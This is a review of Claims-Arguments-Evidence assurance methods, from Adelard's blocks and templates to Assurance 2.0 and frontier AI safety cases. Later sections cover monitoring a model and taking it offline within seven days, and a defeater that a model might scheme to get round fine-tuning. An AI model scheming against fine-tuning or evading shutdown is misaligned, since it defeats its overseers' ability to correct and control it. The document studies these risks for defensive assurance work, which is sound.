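Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) similarly use a calculation block to adjust the confidence in a claim for doubts about its assumptions. They describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic and expect that people will often have to judge the doubts qualitatively. The normal form can therefore accommodate two legs, but it doesn't make it easier to work out what the second leg adds.

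### The helping hand and the plugin

To teach the blocks, Netkachova and colleagues drew a "helping hand", a cheat sheet with hints and questions on a picture of a hand. An author can then ask which block is best at a given point, which is easier than asking how to continue the case. In the shutdown example, "fast enough" is vague, so the author might choose concretion.

They also wrote an ASCE plugin that does some of the drafting. It finds the name of the system in the claim and fills in most of a form. Once the form is complete, the plugin generates the subclaims, the argument and the side-claim, which can be in ordinary words or mathematical notation. The author can edit all of this text. If the author changes the diagram, the plugin updates the wording it generated and keeps anything the author wrote.

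The plugin saves typing and makes it harder to forget the side-claim. It could generate the statement that the total delay is 30 + 50 + 20, but it cannot detect the shared processor. A neatly worded side-claim may also look finished when nobody has justified it.

In a study of a power grid, a side-claim caught a real mistake. Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015), in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, built a case for a reference network of 32 substations under cyber-attack. They wanted to show that the network would lose no more than 20% of its capacity and that each consumer would have power at least 99% of the time. An average across consumers would not be enough, because it could hide a consumer who was permanently cut off.

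They used concretion to limit the claim to specified attacks, and analysed one type, an attack through a substation's firewall. They then used substitution to replace the real grid with a simulation containing more than 1,500 interacting components. The side-claim was that the simulation was equivalent to the grid in operation. When they tried to justify it, they found that they had modelled power consumption as constant, although real consumption varies. Running more simulations wouldn't have revealed this, because every run would have relied on the same assumption.

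This is encouraging, but it is one example from the inventors' own project, and a careful reviewer might have noticed the constant load without using the blocks.

### Templates for autonomous vehicles

A template combines several blocks into a reusable part of a case for one class of problem. Adelard developed a template for autonomous vehicles in TIGARS, a project with City University, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the Witz Corporation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, start from the claim that the vehicle meets its key properties. They admit that this is vague, so whoever writes the case has to specify the vehicle or service and the properties. The template then covers whether the vehicle meets its requirements when it enters service and whether it will continue to meet them as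 its software and surroundings change.

For the vehicle itself, the template first divides the system into components, then divides their properties into attributes such as timing and reliability. The order matters because safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers can measure how often a camera's software misses a pedestrian, but whether that rate is safe depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and its brakes.

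Bloomfield and colleagues found that the verification methods of the time were too immature to support claims about the behaviour of machine-learning components. Their template therefore uses a safety monitor, a simpler component that detects signs of danger and triggers a recovery. The monitor might check the surroundings (for bad weather, say), the internal state of the learned component, or whether that component's outputs stay within set limits. This reduces how much engineers have to prove about the learned component, but they also have to find operating limits that are both safe and useful, and show that the vehicle can recover if it crosses them.

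The TIGARS diagrams often leave out the side-claims to save space, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that a real case would need to supply and justify them. Some omissions are unavoidable, since nobody can say in advance whether the programs in an unbuilt vehicle will share a processor. But anyone who copies such a diagram gets the argument steps without the conditions that make them sound.

Adelard then wrote a fuller set of templates for Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory. The 2021 report covers safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and changes to the autonomous vehicle over time. Bloomfield and colleagues made the templates more like scaffolding, because each vehicle raises questions that its own engineers have to answer. They contrast this with a template like a standard will, in which somebody has already done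 the thinking and the user only fills in the details.

The template's top-level argument replaces the claim that a system is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets its safety requirements. The side-claim is that the requirements capture everything needed for safety, and the template devotes a section to showing that they are well-defined, complete and valid. This is especially hard for machine learning, because an engineer who requires a camera to recognise pedestrians can't write down every image that contains one.

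Adelard held workshops in June and July 2020 at which people from the defence ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates. Feedback was favourable, but in February 2021 the validation was still under way and Adelard had yet to apply the templates to a specific vehicle. TIGARS had also proposed a stricter method, which became Assurance 2.0. It used the same five blocks, but every step had to be deductive where possible.

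### A reliability case for machine learning

Researchers outside Adelard soon used the blocks and the new templates. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, reused Adelard's requirements template near the top of a case for autonomous systems. Further down, they needed a figure for how often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, would make a mistake in use. They divided the possible inputs into small cells and calculated

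λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

Here Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the chance that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, and λ is the overall chance of a mistake. For example, a cell that receives 1% of the inputs and has an error rate of 50% adds half a percentage point to λ.

They demonstrated the method on an artificial set of points in a square, part of a challenge that the rail company Siemens Mobility had set. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation had four steps:

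1. They estimated from the data how far apart points of different colours were, and made the cells small enough that each should contain only one colour. This gave 250 × 250 cells.
2. They estimated how often inputs would fall in each cell by smoothing the pattern of known points into a continuous map.
3. They tried the classifier on random points in each cell and counted its mistakes.
4. They combined the results with the formula and calculated a margin for sampling error.

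The estimate was 0.004891, or about one mistake in 204 inputs, and the 97.5% upper bound was 0.004899. Yet the classifier's error rate on its test data was 0.0180, nearly four times as high. If the test data were typical of real use, that error rate is also an estimate of λ, and the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

A likely reason is that Dong and colleagues decided the correct colour for cells with no known points by a vote among the classifier's own answers. A classifier that was wrong throughout such a cell was therefore counted as making no errors there. Their other two artificial datasets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error was 0.0800 and the upper bound only 0.0083, but with dense data they were much closer, at 0.0079 and 0.0053. The smoothing may also have contributed.

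The margin is also doubtful. With the published variance of 0.000004, the upper bound for the traffic-light example would be about 0.0088. The printed bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation instead.

A side-claim should expose assumptions like the one about empty cells. Dong and colleagues state it openly, and the main thing to justify in their template is that the four steps are sound. A reviewer who looked only at the upper bound would miss the problem, because the bound allows for sampling error but not for false assumptions. Dong and colleagues later adapted the method to images, where there are far too many cells to test them all, and tried it in case studies with a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle.

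Their work shows that people outside Adelard could use the blocks, though the two groups were connected. Dstl paid for Adelard's templates and employed two of the paper's authors, one of whom was on the distribution list for Adelard's report. The inventors had already used the blocks to draft guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency and to teach a master's course. They reported that the blocks captured most of the arguments in the defence, medical, financial and nuclear cases they reviewed, but gave no figure.

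None of these projects tested whether two engineers would choose the same block for the same argument. Dong and colleagues also did not build their case a second time without the blocks to see which version exposed more mistakes.

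## Assurance 2.0 and safety cases for AI (2020–2026)

Assurance 2.0, the stricter method that grew out of TIGARS, is meant to stop authors from filling in any of the five blocks with subclaims that only suggest the claim above them, or with evidence that would look much the same if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in their 2020 manifesto for the method that every argument step should be deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above rather than only making it more likely, as they do in an inductive step.

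The side-claim usually has to close the gap. If the author can't find one that does, they have to declare the gap, either by adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported as a reminder, or by attaching a defeater to the step. Bloomfield and Rushby expect many such gaps in early drafts and allow a few in a finished case. Their rule is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

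### Weighing the evidence

Deduction can't connect a test report to a claim about the world, so evidence needs a different standard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether software has passed each test, is sound. The evidence is that the oracle did well on the previous version of the software, though the requirements have changed a little since then.

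Engineers may be confident in this oracle, but perhaps they were just as confident before they saw the evidence. It is more informative to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Philosophers call a formula for this a confirmation measure. One that Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed in 1952 is

K = [P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)].

P(e | c) is the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the chance if c is false. K is near 1 for evidence that strongly supports the claim, near 0 for evidence that is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim.

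In an invented example, a sound oracle has a 95% chance of a good record on the old version, and an unsound one has a 78% chance because most of its likely mistakes concern the new requirements. K is then 0.17/1.73, or about 0.10. If the engineers already thought the oracle 90% likely to be sound, this record raises their confidence only to 92%. A fresh check against the current requirements, which a sound oracle had a 95% chance of passing and an unsound one only 5%, would give K = 0.90 and raise their confidence to 99%.

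Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure for the old record at zero unless the engineers know more about the oracle and the requirements. That seems slightly harsh, since the record would probably expose an oracle that misjudged an unchanged requirement. In most cases they don't want engineers to calculate K. They accept rough judgements of low, medium and high, provided someone has considered how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

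The same reasoning helps with choosing a second piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, show that a second piece adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone but expected if the claim is also true. After many successful tests, another success is already expected, so static analysis of the code is more useful. This gives some mathematical backing to the multi-legged arguments of the 1990s, although the probabilities are no easier to obtain.

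They also separate what engineers measured from what the measurement means. In the Second World War, American analysts counted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The count covered only aircraft that had survived, so it showed where an aircraft could be hit and still get home, not where it needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes. An author who has to write the measured claim and the useful claim separately is more likely to notice the difference.

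### Where the doubt goes

One can fairly object that requiring arguments to be deductive only moves doubt into the side-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby concede the logic of this objection. A side-claim is one more premise, because "if the side-claim holds, the subclaims imply the claim" is equivalent to "the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the claim".

For example, an author may argue that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each hazard on a list. The step becomes deductive if the author adds a side-claim that the list is complete and that the argument covers combinations of hazards. The evidence for the side-claim might be that a competent team diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis. A diligent team can still miss hazards, so the step from that evidence to the side-claim is inductive.

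They reply that an inductive step contains an unspecified doubt, and that a doubt is easier to investigate once it has been identified and located. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

This is a good reply when the side-claim is specific. A reviewer can check whether two programs share a processor much more easily than whether an argument about response times is "strong". The reply is weaker when the side-claim is that nobody has overlooked a hazard, because stating this does little to make it more likely to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that an argument over hazards shows only that the people who wrote it know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

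### Four views of confidence

The 2024 paper describes four ways to judge a case: logical soundness, probability, challenge through defeaters, and residual risk. Soundness comes first, and it requires that the steps fit together and that people accept the justification for each step and the weight of each piece of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only for a case that has already been judged sound. They chose this order in response to Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a case and got implausible results from every method by altering its inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods were using probability to judge the logic as well. Their approach may solve the problem, but as of the 2022 report they had not yet tried it on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

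They offer two ways to pass probabilities up a decomposition step with n subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W. The product rule multiplies them:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

This is right if the claims are independent. The more cautious rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a claim is 1 minus its probability. The result is a lower limit and doesn't require independence:

P(C) ≥ P(W) + P(S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) − n.

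| Subclaims | Confidence in each, and in the side-claim | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Confidence falls quickly as a case grows. If every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, a case four levels deep rests on 4⁴ = 256 pieces of evidence and assumptions. With 99% confidence in each, the product rule gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim, and the sum of doubts gives zero.

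Airliners are much safer than such a figure suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the rules ignore features such as redundant equipment and control systems that quickly correct small errors. They also let assessors raise the figure for a well-justified step. They think the absolute numbers mean little and use them to find the weak parts of a case or compare two versions of it.

The 2022 report also describes a method for predicting how safe a system will be, which combines prior confidence that the system has no critical faults with a record of failure-free operation. The method is useful only if that prior confidence is above 90%. The propagation rules are unlikely to produce confidence that high, which leaves a gap in Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, so they expect people to judge the case as a whole.

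The two other views concern doubts. Anyone who suspects a flaw attaches a defeater describing it. The team can then show that the defeater is mistaken or change the system or argument to address it. Either way, the record stays in the case so a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. The practice is meant to counter confirmation bias. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team write a "countercase", which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

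Some doubts will remain. For example, a system may be built to tolerate two faults, with good evidence that this is enough, and still encounter a third. The team has to estimate the likelihood and consequences of such a doubt and decide openly whether to accept it. Small doubts can add up, so the team also has to count them. If a code-checking program raises alarms it can't resolve and a person, who may be wrong, dismisses them, ten dismissals may be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

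### CLARISSA and the drone

ASCE has had defeater nodes since version 5.1. The more ambitious tools are in CLARISSA, a prototype built on ASCE and funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Honeywell led the project, working with Adelard, the research institute SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas.

One example is ArduCopter, an autonomous quadcopter with a monitor that watches for danger. CLARISSA inserts the monitor's name into a template for showing that software requirements are correct, and generates that part of the case. Someone must first establish that the requirements are written in CLEAR, the Honeywell notation for which experts developed the template. Reviewers don't have to re-examine reasoning that experts have already approved, but they still have to check that it suits this drone.

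CLARISSA also checks the logic. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer attaches a defeater to the ArduCopter case, objecting that the requirements don't cover a loss of satellite navigation. CLARISSA marks the claim about the requirements, and every claim that depends on it, as "unsupported". If the team shows that the objection is wrong, the marks disappear.

If the objection is right, the claims stay unsupported, but CLARISSA doesn't mark them false, because an objection can defeat an argument without showing that its conclusion is wrong. Likewise, a false subclaim makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false, since a drone with a bad monitor might be safe for some other reason.

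These checks save a reviewer from tracing the effects of each objection by hand. But CLARISSA doesn't interpret the wording of claims, so a trivial objection affects the case as much as a fatal one until somebody investigates it. It also treats every step as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this default because a defeater, unlike an unticked box, can record the reason for a disagreement. But it makes a step nobody has read look the same as one a reviewer has approved.

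### Seven days to switch off a model

This method is hard to apply to machine learning. The 2024 paper requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, and the 2022 report warns that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a learned system after the fact, because the system lacks a design that could supply them. AI researchers have still taken an interest in CAE, and the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended it.

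The most detailed test was *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, February 2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to the risk that criminals would use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for cyberattacks. It was based on a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues that uses CAE blocks. The template is for an "inability argument", in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, rather than that safeguards will prevent it. The top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, divides into claims about known and novel kinds of attack.

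Developers cannot test a model's ability to carry out an attack that no one has thought of, so for novel attacks they have to notice the first one and react. Barrett and colleagues wrote out a small part of that argument, with the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part has three stages, each with evidence and a side-claim, plus a further side-claim that no time is lost between stages. They chose illustrative values for the seven resulting probabilities.

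| Part of the argument | Evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between stages | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The product rule gives 0.17 for the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the cautious rule gives zero. The inputs are made up, so neither result describes a real developer. Working backwards is more informative. For 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven inputs has to be about 99.3%, and these inputs cover only a fragment of the whole case. One of them is the chance that executives will switch off a valuable product within a day, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify 99.3% for that.

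Still, the calculation is too strict in one respect. If detection takes two days and revision takes four, the developer meets the seven-day limit, but the rules count the late detection as a failure. Because the subclaims are sufficient but not necessary for the claim, even a correct joint probability would only be a lower limit on the claim's probability. Another weakness, which Barrett and colleagues point out, is that the stages may share staff and a budget and so may fail together.

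To get better inputs, they tried an automated version of the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their 50 "experts" were copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

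The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the template were to be upheld. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round fine-tuning. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers. Barrett and colleagues value this because outsiders can reproduce the estimates, but copies of one model may agree because they share the same mistakes. Good results on public forecasting questions are also only indirect evidence of how well the panel can predict a developer's private decisions.

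They also proposed a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. It adds the probability that the defeater will be upheld to the confidence gained if it is refuted, then divides by the effort required. The objection that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks scored (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38. The objection that executives under pressure would ignore the shutdown procedure scored (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. Because the score adds the two quantities, probability far outweighs the confidence gained. The first objection would still score 1.25 if refuting it added no confidence. Teams can adjust the weights, but multiplying probability by the damage an upheld defeater would do might work better.

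Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any doubt that remains, and here the doubt is whether monitoring will catch unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues found no convincing way to estimate the likelihood or consequences of such attacks. The method also sets no threshold for the weight of evidence or for overall confidence. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from an attack, and adding a category of "contextual doubt" for conditions outside the developer's control.

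They still recommend the method, because searching for defeaters and hidden assumptions improves a case even when the final number is useless. They also want common guidelines for assessing confidence, and outside reviewers to attack the case. Few practitioners seem to expect much from the numbers either. Of the 19 interviewed in a study the paper cites, only one viewed quantitative methods positively, and 13 viewed them negatively.

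### Which AI safety cases use CAE

By 2026 "safety case" had become a common term in AI, but using the term doesn't imply using Adelard's notation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses CAE and offers a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, along with reusable templates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares frontier AI safety cases with the older engineering tradition, in which a safety case is maintained from the start of development until the system is retired, and gives GSN as its example of a notation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, by which it means safety arguments based on evidence. This general description doesn't indicate that OpenAI uses CAE.

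In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write the code for its products. They used Assurance 2.0 to build a CAE case for the whole system. The part about the model drew on Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, the risk that a model secretly pursues its own aims.

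The RobotCorp case had timing problems like those in the cyber example. The model might become more capable while the claim about it remained in place, and taking the agent offline would not affect code already in robots that customers had bought. Barrett and colleagues also found that a company like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model it buys, but frontier developers don't currently make such cases available.

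Their main concern is that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. In the past, people had to understand a system to write a good case for it, but AI can now produce a coherent one. They therefore want the person who approves deployment to make a separate claim, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and to support it by explaining the case, predicting what the system will do and challenging the argument. They also want that person to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They have devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.
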